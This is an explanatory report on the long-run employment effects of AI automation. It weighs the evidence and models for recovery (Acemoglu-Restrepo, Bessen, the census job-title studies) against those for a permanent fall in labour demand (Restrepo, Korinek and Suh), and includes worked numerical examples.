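# Long-term employment effects of AI automation: which evidence gaps matter most for labour-market policy

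## How AI can change employment, and what the long run means

The long-term employment effects of AI automation are the changes in the number of people working, their hours and their pay that remain after an economy has adjusted to AI. That adjustment takes decades, and AI systems came into wide use only about four years ago, so nobody has observed these effects yet. Economists reason about them from theory, earlier technologies and early data, and they disagree. Some expect employment to recover, as it did after earlier waves of mechanisation. Others expect a permanent fall in demand for human work. A third group thinks total employment may hold up while people who lose a job, or never get a first one, are worse off for the rest of their careers. A government that believed the first group would pay for a few years of support and retraining. If the second group is right, people will need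 income from a source other than wages.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A single system can answer customers, draft contracts, analyse accounts and write software. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though their ability still varies across kinds of work. Use at work is already common. In May 2026, 45% of US workers used generative AI (which produces text, images, audio or video) for their jobs, according to a national survey reported in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues,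 2026). In the euro area, 44% of employed people in a European Central Bank survey use AI at least weekly and about 18% use it daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026). The share of working hours that involve AI is much smaller. In the second quarter of 2026, US workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours and estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their hours, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

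### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most economists who study automation start from tasks, because a machine seldom takes over a whole job at once. A job can lose several of its tasks and survive with a different mix. *Customer Service Representatives*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists seven typical duties: answering questions, giving information about products, taking orders and payments, reviewing and changing accounts, handling returns or complaints, recording what happened, and passing hard cases to a supervisor. A system that answers routine questions well may be of little use with a furious customer and a disputed refund. The effect of AI on office work also seems to vary by task. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent AI users told the polling firm Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, while most reported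 no change in collaboration.

The standard account of what happens next comes from *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo separate three forces. Displacement is the fall in demand for labour when machines do tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises that demand, because automation makes output cheaper, people buy more, and more workers are needed for the tasks that machines still cannot do. New work, which they call reinstatement, consists of tasks that did not exist before and that people do better than machines.

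Suppose a phone company's support staff spend an average of ten minutes on each contact, and an AI system that handles the simple questions cuts this to seven. The same number of contacts then needs 30% fewer staff hours. This reduction, called displacement, is easier to calculate than AI's other effects on employment.

The productivity effect depends on how buyers respond. Because each contact is now cheaper, the company may open its lines at night or replace an email form with live chat, and customers will get in touch more often. Contacts would have to rise by 43% to restore the original staff hours. If the cost of a contact, including the software, fell by 20%, that would take a demand elasticity (the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent) of a little over two. Demand for phone support is unlikely to respond that strongly, because few people want more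 of it for its own sake. But *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), points out that consumers may spend what they save in other sectors. Cheaper phone plans, for example, leave people more money for restaurant meals, so restaurants hire more staff. Total employment could recover in this way even if no support jobs came back.

In *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways*, the consultancy Forrester expects junior representatives to take on new work: managing teams of AI agents, stepping in when a case needs human judgement, and giving the agents feedback. This forecast is about job descriptions. The more agents one person can supervise, the fewer people this work would employ.

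The occupation is shrinking. It had about 2.8 million jobs in the United States in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a 5% fall, or 153,700 jobs, by 2034, as self-service systems take over simple requests and people keep the complex ones. It also projects about 341,700 openings a year, all to replace workers who move on or retire, so an occupation can shrink for a decade while employers keep hiring. The decline may be faster than projected. Gizmodo reported a drop of 130,180 representatives, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025. The two figures come from different statistical series, and neither separates the effect of AI from other influences on call-centre employment.

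For a whole industry or economy, a piece of accounting ties the three forces together:

total pay = value of output × labour share

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. Displacement lowers it, the productivity effect raises output, and new work raises the labour share again. Suppose output is worth 100 and workers receive 60. If automation then cuts the labour share from 60% to 54%, output has to grow by 11% to keep total pay at 60. If it grows by only 5%, total pay falls to 56.7 unless new tasks raise the labour share to about 57%, which is not guaranteed. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

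### What counts as an employment effect

Total pay is wages multiplied by the amount of work, so it can fall because of fewer jobs, shorter hours or lower wages. People use "employment effects" to mean any of these and several other outcomes, and the measures often diverge.

The unemployment rate misleads most often. It is the share of the labour force without a job, and the labour force includes only people who have a job or are looking for one. In a town of 1,000 adults where 600 work and 40 are looking for work, the unemployment rate is 40 out of 640, or 6.3%. If 20 of the 40 decide that there is nothing for them and stop looking, they become what economists call discouraged workers and are no longer counted. The rate then falls to 20 out of 620, or 3.2%, even though nobody has found a job. The change does show up in the participation rate, the share of adults in the labour force, which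 falls from 64% to 62%.

In November 2026, US employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected 90,000 new ones, yet the unemployment rate dipped to 4%, its lowest since January 2025, as the Associated Press reported in *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026). The labour force had shrunk by 178,000 people, and participation had fallen to 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell for what economists call the wrong reason. Not everyone who leaves the labour force is discouraged, and the Associated Press points to retiring baby boomers and the crackdown on immigration. Monthly job counts are also unreliable. The same release cut September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).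 These figures do not isolate an effect of AI, but a support worker who lost a job to AI and gave up looking for another would lower the job count without adding to the number of unemployed.

Hours can fall while the number of jobs stays the same. A firm that moves everyone from 40 hours a week to 36 cuts its use of labour by a tenth without dismissing anyone.

Wages can also change independently of employment. According to Rainey's figures, US hourly pay rose by 3% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought less even with unemployment at 4%. The same technology can even move wages and employment in opposite directions, and Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that much depends on which tasks it takes over. When it handles the tasks that need little expertise, the specialists who remain can become more valuable. When it makes expert skill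 available to everyone, more people qualify for the work, and employment may grow as pay falls. A support system that gives a trainee the answers a ten-year veteran used to know from memory could well have this second effect.

Finally, the labour share can fall during a boom. If national income rises from 100 to 120 and total pay from 60 to 66, workers as a group are better off, but their share drops from 60% to 55%. That drop might not matter much to someone concerned about poverty, but it would matter to a finance ministry that raises most of its revenue from wages.

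### Exposure, adoption and comparisons between groups

To connect these outcomes with AI, researchers need to know which workers it affects. Many start from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with, whether or not anyone uses it. If AI could help with five of the seven support duties, exposure would be about 70%. Scores differ in what they count as help. Bick and colleagues describe one widely used score that counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least double a worker's productivity in it. Customer support ranks high on most lists. CMSWire reports that the AI company Anthropic ranked it second among all occupations in 2026, with more than 70% of tasks exposed. However, Anthropic's measure draws on observed use, so it mixes what AI could do with what people already use it for.

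Adoption is actual use by a worker or a firm. The UK government's AI and Future of Work Unit wrote that "exposure is not adoption" in the *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026). About 70% of UK workers were in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, but only around one firm in five used AI or planned to. Bick and colleagues asked US workers which of their main tasks they used generative AI for, and compared the answers with six exposure scores. Depending on the score, exposure accounted for between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. Clerical work stood out for its high exposure and low adoption, with only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks using generative AI, compared with 81.2% of computer programmers.

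Their explanation is that a worker adopts AI for a task only if the gain outweighs the drawbacks of using it. The drawbacks may be large because the task involves confidential data or because the worker lacks the skills to use the tool well. The exposure score may also be wrong about the gain. In their model, a task's contribution to output is the product of its share of all work, the share of workers who use AI for it, and the gain for those who do. An exposure score relates only to the last of these. A task that makes up 2% of all work, with 40% adoption and a 30% gain, contributes 0.24% of output. Universal adoption would raise this to 0.6%.

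The share of firms that have adopted AI differs from the share of workers who use it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers said they used it. Survey wording explains some of such gaps. Neither figure measures how much they use it. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 US adults, found that 45% of workers used AI at least monthly, but 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

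To compare a more affected group with a less affected one, researchers usually use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the less affected group's change over time from the more affected group's. For example, Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 US occupations the government had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8%. The difference is −1.0 percentage point. The 18 occupations held about 10 million jobs, so they ended the year with roughly 100,000 fewer jobs than if they had grown at the overall rate.

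Attributing the shortfall to AI requires assuming that both groups would have changed at the same rate without it. There is good reason to doubt that here, because exposed occupations also tend to be sensitive to interest rates and the business cycle, as the UK government warns, and either could produce the same gap. Even a flawless comparison measures only the difference between the groups, so it misses any effect common to both, which economists call the missing intercept.

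### The short run and the long run

Economists define the short run and the long run by what has had time to change. In the short run, firms' organisation, prices and workers' skills stay roughly as they were. In the long run, all of these have adjusted, along with wages, the number of competing firms and the occupations young people choose. For a technology that affects most kinds of work, the long run means decades.

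In the first year, the phone company installs the system, stops replacing staff who leave, and charges customers what it charged before. Support hours fall and the savings go to profit. Some years later, rivals have the same system and compete on price, so the savings reach customers, who spend them on other things. Former support staff have found other jobs, retrained, retired or stopped looking for work. After twenty years, hardly anyone under forty has trained for the old job, companies have rebuilt their service around the technology, and some people work in occupations that had no name in 2026. An economist could correctly measure a different effect on employment at each of these three points.

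Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that most theoretical models compare an economy in equilibrium before a new technology with one in equilibrium after it. These models leave out the transition, when displaced workers go through unemployment, their skills do not match the vacancies, and wages adjust slowly. Such a model may correctly show employment returning to its old level, but a government cannot use it to tell whether the recovery will take five years or thirty. A thirty-year recovery would outlast the remaining working life of someone who loses a support job at 45.

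## The case that employment will recover

People who expect employment to recover point first to history. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes history as the strongest argument for seeing AI as a gradual technology like those before it. Earlier technologies reduced demand for labour in some occupations, but new jobs and industries appeared and total employment grew. Economists credit that growth to the productivity effect and new work.

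Few people who hold this view expect a painless recovery. The labour economist Guy Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, meaning unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 that lasts longer. But in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) expects falling wages and costly moves for many workers, in bursts spread over years and probably decades. Berger thinks naive forecasts focus on how much AI can produce and neglect demand. If output grows enormously, somebody has to buy it, and forecasters who predict rapid growth with mass unemployment seldom explain what people would be buying.

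Daron Acemoglu's forecast supports a narrower claim, that the effects over ten years will be small. He expects AI to raise US GDP by a total of 1.1% to 1.6% over a decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) sets out the method, which multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI made 5% of the economy's tasks 20% cheaper, productivity would rise by 1%. If AI changes so few tasks in ten years, it cannot displace a large part of the workforce in that time.

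Acemoglu's forecast may already be too low. US workers estimated in mid-2026 that generative AI was saving them 2.2% of their hours. If they used all of that time to produce more, and labour accounts for about 60% of national income, output would be about 1.3% higher, which is roughly the gain Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade. Workers may overestimate the saving or spend it on longer breaks, so this is an upper bound on what the tools were adding then. It is weak evidence of what tools will add in 2030. A small gain in output is also not entirely good for employment, because it means a weaker productivity effect, which is one of the forces that should bring jobs back.

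Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that its effects will be slowed by how fast people and organisations can change. For instance, AI may find drug candidates faster, but clinical trials will still take years. A slow transition is easier on people who already have jobs. According to official projections, about 12% of US customer service representatives leave the occupation each year, so employers could shrink it by a tenth in a year without dismissing anyone. People who would have filled those vacancies would still have to find other work.

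### When cheaper output brings jobs back

The economist James Bessen worked out when automation adds jobs in the industry that automates. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, starts with output q = A × L, where L is labour and A is output per worker. If firms compete and wages are their only cost, the price is the wage divided by A. Customers buy a quantity D(p) at price p, so the industry employs

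L = D(p) / A

When A rises, each unit takes less labour to produce, but the price also falls, which raises demand, D(p). A 1% rise in A changes employment by about (ε − 1)%, where ε is the elasticity of demand, so employment rises only if ε is greater than 1.

For a bigger change, let labour per unit and the price both fall by 20%, and keep the elasticity constant. Sales are then 0.8^(−ε) times what they were, and each unit takes 0.8 times as much labour, so employment is

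0.8 × 0.8^(−ε) = 0.8^(1 − ε)

times its old level. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment is about 11% lower. With an elasticity of 1 it is unchanged, and with an elasticity of 2 it is 25% higher. Bessen points out a consequence that runs against common sense: where demand is elastic enough and people still do part of the work, faster technical progress creates jobs faster.

Whether employment recovers depends heavily on whether the price falls as much as the labour needed per unit of output. If wages are half of a firm's costs and nothing else gets cheaper, a 20% saving in labour lowers the price by only 10%. Employment is then 11% lower at a demand elasticity of 1, and still about 1% lower at an elasticity of 2. The effect is the same if firms keep half the saving as profit or pay it to the supplier of the AI system. This is why the phone company described earlier needed an elasticity well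 above 1.

Jobs lost in one industry can also return in another. In the simple model with an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend 11% less on the product, and the industry's wage bill falls by the same amount. Customers can spend that money elsewhere, and if what they buy takes as much labour per dollar, total demand for labour returns to its original level. If it takes half as much, only half of the lost work comes back. So we need to ask how much labour those purchases require, as well as Berger's question of who buys the output. Berger allows for this, listing a shift from labour-intensive to capital-intensive sectors among the ways AI could affect the labour market without automating anything.

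### Textiles, steel and cars

Bessen tested the model on three American industries. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed about three times as much labour. Employment in steel and car manufacturing also grew for decades while productivity rose fast. Employment later fell. US makers of broadwoven textiles employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and the number in primary steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Trade accounts for some of these losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

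The explanation is that people put a product to its most valuable uses first. When cloth was expensive, a family bought one set of clothes. As it got cheaper they bought more clothes, and eventually curtains. At some point they had nearly all the cloth they wanted, and a further price cut sold very little more. Bessen's estimates of the demand elasticity, which he calls very rough, follow this course:

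| Industry | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

These figures depend partly on the model's assumptions. Bessen assumed that the values people place on different uses follow a lognormal distribution, under which the elasticity always falls as the price falls. The data could affect only how fast it fell. The rise and fall of employment is better evidence, and the fitted curves track it closely over long periods in all three industries.

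If services behave like cloth, AI's effect on employment in an occupation depends on how much unmet demand there is for that occupation's services. Many people who could use a lawyer or a private tutor cannot afford one, so demand there may be elastic. Demand for tax preparation may be less elastic, because few households need more than one return. Bessen reports that paralegal employment grew as software for searching legal documents spread. Berger notes that software developers' share of US employment has risen over the past year, although AI has changed their work more than most. Both increases are consistent with elastic demand, but either could have other causes.

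Bessen limited the argument to ten or twenty years from 2019, partly because demand eventually becomes saturated and partly because the formula assumes that the work still requires people. Of 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. Nearly all automation over the following sixty years was partial. Once machines do an entire job, the elasticity of demand no longer affects employment in it.

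### New job titles since 1940

Even where demand is satisfied, people may move into work that did not exist before. The best evidence comes from the reference book that US census clerks use to classify jobs. Respondents describe their work in their own words, and clerks match each answer to one of about 35,000 occupation titles. When descriptions of a job that fits none of them keep appearing, managers decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. They added "airplane designer" in the 1950 edition, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

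In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) looked for new job titles in successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of occupations from 1940 to 2018. They excluded rewordings, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed. They estimate that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

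The 60% is an estimate, because the Census Bureau did not record how many workers held each title. The researchers assumed that employment was proportional to titles, so if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they put 5% of its workers in new work. The same team has since examined individual workers' descriptions of their jobs in confidential survey responses. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970, compared with about one in three under the older method. The 60% is therefore probably too high, although the newer study's matching rules lean towards classifying a job as old, and the gap between the two methods may be narrower for titles that have had longer to spread.

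Neither figure measures how many jobs technology created. The list also includes tattooers, hypnotherapists and conference planners, whose titles seem to reflect changing tastes, incomes and demographics. In the 2026 study, only about a third of the people employed in new work, or about 6% of all workers, had titles linked to technology. A new title also may not mean an extra job, since someone who installs solar panels might otherwise have been an electrician.

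The 2024 study does test separately for cause. Autor and his co-authors compared the text of US patents with occupations. They classed patents that resembled what an occupation produces as augmentation, since these might make its output better or more varied, and patents that resembled the tasks its workers perform as automation. To separate cause from coincidence, they used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict later patents. They found that augmentation caused new job titles to appear and employment in the occupation to grow, while automation reduced employment and produced no new work. The results also suggest that the harm from automation has grown over the past four decades while the benefit from augmentation has not, though they warn that their measures are too coarse to settle this.

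There is good evidence that some technologies create new work, but there is no general rule that automation creates jobs to replace those it eliminates. The evidence comes from comparing occupations with one another, so it cannot show what happened to total employment. It also doesn't establish how much AI will augment workers rather than replace them. An AI system that drafts contracts could let a small law firm offer services it couldn't offer before, but it could also replace the firm's junior staff.

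New work also depends on the rest of the economy. In the 2024 study, new titles appeared more slowly in occupations exposed to competition from Chinese imports, and faster where demographic changes raised demand. If displacement left many households poorer, they would buy less, and the new occupations that come from rising incomes would presumably appear more slowly, so the recovery would be weakest when displacement was largest.

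New work often goes to different people from those who lost the old work, and disproportionately to the young and highly educated. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980, less of the new work for people without a college education has been in middle-paid jobs, and new low-paid jobs in personal and health services have offset most of that decline. Technology-linked job titles pay about 4% more than comparable older jobs, but the premium is larger for newer titles than for older ones. David Autor explains in MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* that expertise loses its scarcity value as it spreads, and that new work also gets automated.

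### New work from AI so far

The most quoted figure comes from LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026), which reports at least 1.3 million AI-related job opportunities created in the past two years, including data annotators, AI engineers and forward-deployed engineers (who set up AI systems at a customer's site). The World Economic Forum (2026) repeats it as 1.3 million new roles and adds over 600,000 data-centre jobs. An opportunity is not necessarily a filled job, and the figure does not subtract jobs lost elsewhere. LinkedIn describes the roles as less than five years old, but the census index has listed artificial intelligence specialists since 2000. Some of the 1.3 million probably come from growth in older occupations, which helps employment but is not new work.

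Noahpinion's *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take* reports survey answers that look more balanced. Among firms using AI, 11% said it had introduced a task nobody there had been doing, and 10% said it had performed a task that an employee used to do. The post concludes that new tasks are probably keeping up with automated ones for now. The answers can't establish this, because they count firms and not hours of work. One firm may have handed half its customer support to AI while another added a weekly report, which AI may well be writing. Workers in Denmark also report new tasks, but it is just as unclear how much labour those take.

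New tasks are central to Acemoglu's own theory, but he is doubtful. He thinks nobody knows yet where people's new tasks will come from with generative AI.

### Whether the past is a guide

Past machines could do only a narrow range of tasks, so people remained better than them at most tasks, including nearly all the new ones. When AT&T introduced mechanical telephone switches between 1920 and 1940, the number of local operators fell by 50% to 80% within a decade in the cities that changed over, according to evidence that Autor and colleagues cite. But the switches could only connect calls, so jobs typing letters or selling insurance remained open to the people who would have become operators.

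The inference from history assumes that people will do new work better or more cheaply than machines, since only then does it restore the demand for labour. AI may erode that advantage. A system that can answer support calls may also be able to supervise other systems that answer them, which is the new work Forrester expects support staff to take on. SIEPR's economists list further differences from past technologies that worry those who doubt employment will recover: AI is spreading unusually fast, it mainly affects cognitive work, and it reaches much of white-collar employment at once. Only a handful of past technologies are comparable, and all of them affected a narrower range of work, so the recovery of employment after each one is weak evidence about AI.

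New jobs may not restore human employment if AI competes for them too. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a market of 300 job seekers and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for vacancies alongside people, at 70% of the human wage. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, employment would rise under Bessen's formula. Firms in the simulation did expand, from 245 positions to 291, but AI took over a third of the filled positions and human unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. The rise was 4.1 points at an elasticity of 2 and close to zero at 8. These elasticities are not directly comparable with Bessen's because they describe demand for a single firm's product, which is usually more elastic than demand for a whole industry's. Wages are fixed and the other parameters are also stylised, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

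Economists have long argued that there is always more work because people always want more goods. In 1891 David Schloss mockingly called the opposite belief, that the amount of work is fixed, the theory of the lump of labour. Autor and colleagues reply that the demand for labour keeps pace with productivity only if the labour share is constant, and in the United States that share has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s.

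Defenders of the recovery view reply that AI can do a task and still be far from taking over the job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Ten years later, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that US regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products and that there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against a patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report. The case does not show that AI raised demand for radiologists, since an ageing population has helped to keep them busy, but it does show how much of a job can remain after software becomes good at its best-known task.

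Bottlenecks of this kind protect employment more than one might expect, up to a point. If AI did 80% of the hours in a job at negligible cost, each worker could produce five times as much. At 99%, each could produce a hundred times as much. If the price fell in proportion and the elasticity of demand stayed at one, employment would be the same in both cases, but it would drop to zero at 100%. Healthy employment figures are therefore poor evidence that the remaining tasks are safe. In practice, employment would probably start to decline before AI did the whole job, because demand saturates long before a price has fallen by 99%.

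Liability is a second reason to keep people involved. Patients and courts want a person who answers for a diagnosis, and a hospital may want one even when the software makes fewer mistakes. However, governments and insurers can change liability rules. Kapoor and colleagues treat such obstacles as the starting point for reform and ask, for example, how drug testing could become faster. On their account, organisational change determines the speed of the transition, but this does not guarantee any particular level of employment afterwards.

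The preference for human service could last longer. People may still want a human therapist or a live musician however good the alternative is. Sommeliers and drama therapists are among the recent additions to the census index. How many jobs this preference would support depends on what customers will pay. Someone who prefers a human tutor at the same price may choose an AI tutor that costs a twentieth as much.

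The case for recovery therefore depends on two quantities that the historical evidence cannot supply. One is the current demand elasticity of the services that AI makes cheaper. In 2019, Bessen called the demand response to AI an empirical question. Answering it requires price and quantity data for each service, from markets where the savings have reached customers.

The other is how quickly new work for people appears. Job titles introduced between 1930 and 1950 accounted for 7.2% of workers in 1950, and those introduced since 1970 accounted for 18.3% in 2011–2023. Both come to a little under 4% of workers per decade, though Autor and colleagues caution that employment in new titles does not build up evenly. Neither figure covers generative AI, because the latest index of job titles in their data dates from 2018. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*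 points out that studies of AI and labour demand concentrate on existing occupations. For now, someone whose job is to supervise a team of AI agents will probably appear in those studies as a customer service representative or a manager.

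## The case that demand for human work will fall permanently

Employment recovered after earlier technologies because people remained better or cheaper than machines at most kinds of work. Economists who take a permanent fall in demand for human work seriously ask what would happen if AI ended that advantage. Pascual Restrepo, who developed the account of displacement and new work with Acemoglu, works out the consequences for wages and output in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He concludes that people could keep working, at higher average pay than in a world without AI, while the share of national income going to wages fell towards zero.

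### Restrepo's model

Restrepo makes two assumptions. The first is that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do every kind of economically valuable work if they have enough computing power, or compute. The second is that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, "compute" stands for a bundle of computing power and energy. For each kind of work,

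work done = human labour + compute / α

where α is the compute it takes to replicate one unit of human labour. If an hour of customer support takes 6 units of compute, then 100 staff hours and 600 units of compute together provide 200 hours of support. While AI cannot do the work at all, α is infinite and only the human labour counts.

Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy needs ever more bottleneck work to keep growing, and unless the quantity of that work keeps rising, its price rises without limit. Likely examples are growing food, producing energy and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while the rest of the economy grows, without its price becoming exorbitant. Restrepo's examples include the arts, hospitality, judicial work and customer support, though he offers them only as illustrations.

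In the long run, AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If AI did everything except grow food, other goods would become ever more plentiful while food did not, and the price of food would rise until it was profitable to move compute into farming. The usual argument from comparative advantage, that AI should specialise in what it does relatively best and leave the rest to people, fails for the same reason. In the slides *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo imagines AI making the bread and people making the wine. As compute grew, the world would have more and more bread but hardly any wine, so it would be profitable to have AI make wine as well.

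Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, a worker adds to output by saving compute that the economy can use elsewhere. Competition between employers then sets the wage:

hourly wage = value of a unit of compute × units needed to replicate an hour of the work

A unit of compute is worth its opportunity cost, meaning what it would produce in its best alternative use. Suppose an hour on one processor produces goods worth $2. If replicating an hour of customer support takes 6 processor-hours, the support worker earns $12 an hour. If replicating an hour of electrical repair takes 20, the electrician earns $40 an hour. An employer who had to pay $15 for support would buy compute instead, and if support staff cost only $10, employers would compete for them until pay reached $12. Someone who can do both jobs will repair wiring, because that saves more compute.

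Suppose there are 100 million workers, and an hour of their work takes 10 processor-hours to replicate on average. Replicating all their work would then take a billion processors running for the same hours.

| Processors in the economy | Output per hour | Average hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $4 billion | $20 | 50% |
| 9 billion | $20 billion | $20 | 10% |
| 99 billion | $200 billion | $20 | 1% |

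The labour share tends to zero because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not. Wages stay where they are.

A permanent fall in demand for human work could take a long time to arrive. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. At the lower figure for the brain, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computing capacity of the world's computers. That capacity has grown roughly a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace computers would need about another three decades to catch up. The date could be much earlier or later, because AI may need far less compute than a brain for some work and far more for other work.

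### Why wages need not fall to zero

Nobody in this model is unemployable. Even when AI can do a job, the cost of using it sets a positive wage for people who can do the same job. Some supplementary work may never pass to AI, because so many people are available for it that their pay stays below the cost of the compute that would replace them. Jobs in this kind of work are steady, but their wages don't grow.

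Cheaper AI does not necessarily reduce wages. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and be worth twice as much, so wages would be unchanged. A worker's wage falls when AI improves faster at that worker's job than at other jobs.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn at least as much as they would in an economy without AI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they produced before AI existed. In a competitive economy that already uses labour where it adds most, moving them cannot raise total output, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they could produce inside it. If AI also does scientific research, better technology makes both people and compute more productive, and wages keep growing, though more slowly than output.

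The guarantee covers only the total, so individual workers can still lose. Some people earn a premium for a scarce skill that AI cannot yet replicate, and they lose that premium when AI takes over the last task that needs the skill. How suddenly this happens depends on what limits AI. If compute is scarce, firms introduce AI gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and the technology itself is the limit, firms adopt each new capability at once, and pay for the affected skill can drop suddenly.

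Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise Restrepo's approach in *Discussion*, a published comment, but doubt that workers would benefit. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already have many machines to help them. Wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of a job. They also question whether workers would still receive the full value of what they add if the owners of AI became powerful enough to change the rules.

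Their other objections concern what people buy. People don't watch sport to see a task completed efficiently, so an AI athlete may have no value however well it performs. As people get richer, they also spend a growing share of their income on services such as health care and education. If they insist on human carers and teachers, spending on those workers could keep pace with output, so the labour share need not fall to zero.

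Restrepo expects that, with enough compute, AI would overcome most preferences for work done by people. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the world's best, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. On sport and art, he replies in his slides that human performers have to compete with AI-generated entertainment, and that even a priceless art form would bring growing wages only to a select few. That seems right for star athletes but less convincing for nursing or teaching, which employ far more people.

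### The race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how much workers could lose compared with today. In its model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines take over the simplest first. Each step of automation pushes wages up by raising productivity and down by displacing workers. Investment also pushes wages up, because adding machines to do the automated tasks makes human work relatively scarcer and more valuable. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

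| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

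Wages may decline even if the economy never reaches full automation, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In Korinek and Suh's model, the effect on wages depends on the pace of automation. With the parameter values they use, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until the pool of human tasks is shrinking by 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, wages collapse. The model describes a very simple economy, and nobody knows what the thresholds would be in a real one.

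In these simulations the wage starts at about 1.40 units of output and ends at 0.5 in the two AGI scenarios, a fall of nearly two thirds. The final wage equals what workers would earn in the same model without automation. The fall is therefore compatible with Restrepo's result. It also supports the doubt that Thompson and colleagues raise, because workers can be no worse off than in a world without machines and still be much worse off than they are now.

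If production also needs inputs in fixed supply, such as certain minerals, investment has diminishing returns. In one simulation where minerals account for a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even at the business-as-usual pace of automation. Faster technical progress would help wages by raising what everyone produces. Societies could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing after AI became able to do everything.

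### When lower wages become lower employment

Neither model predicts fewer jobs, because in both, everyone works at whatever wage the market offers. A fall in demand for labour therefore lowers only pay or the labour share, and concluding that employment would also fall requires a further argument.

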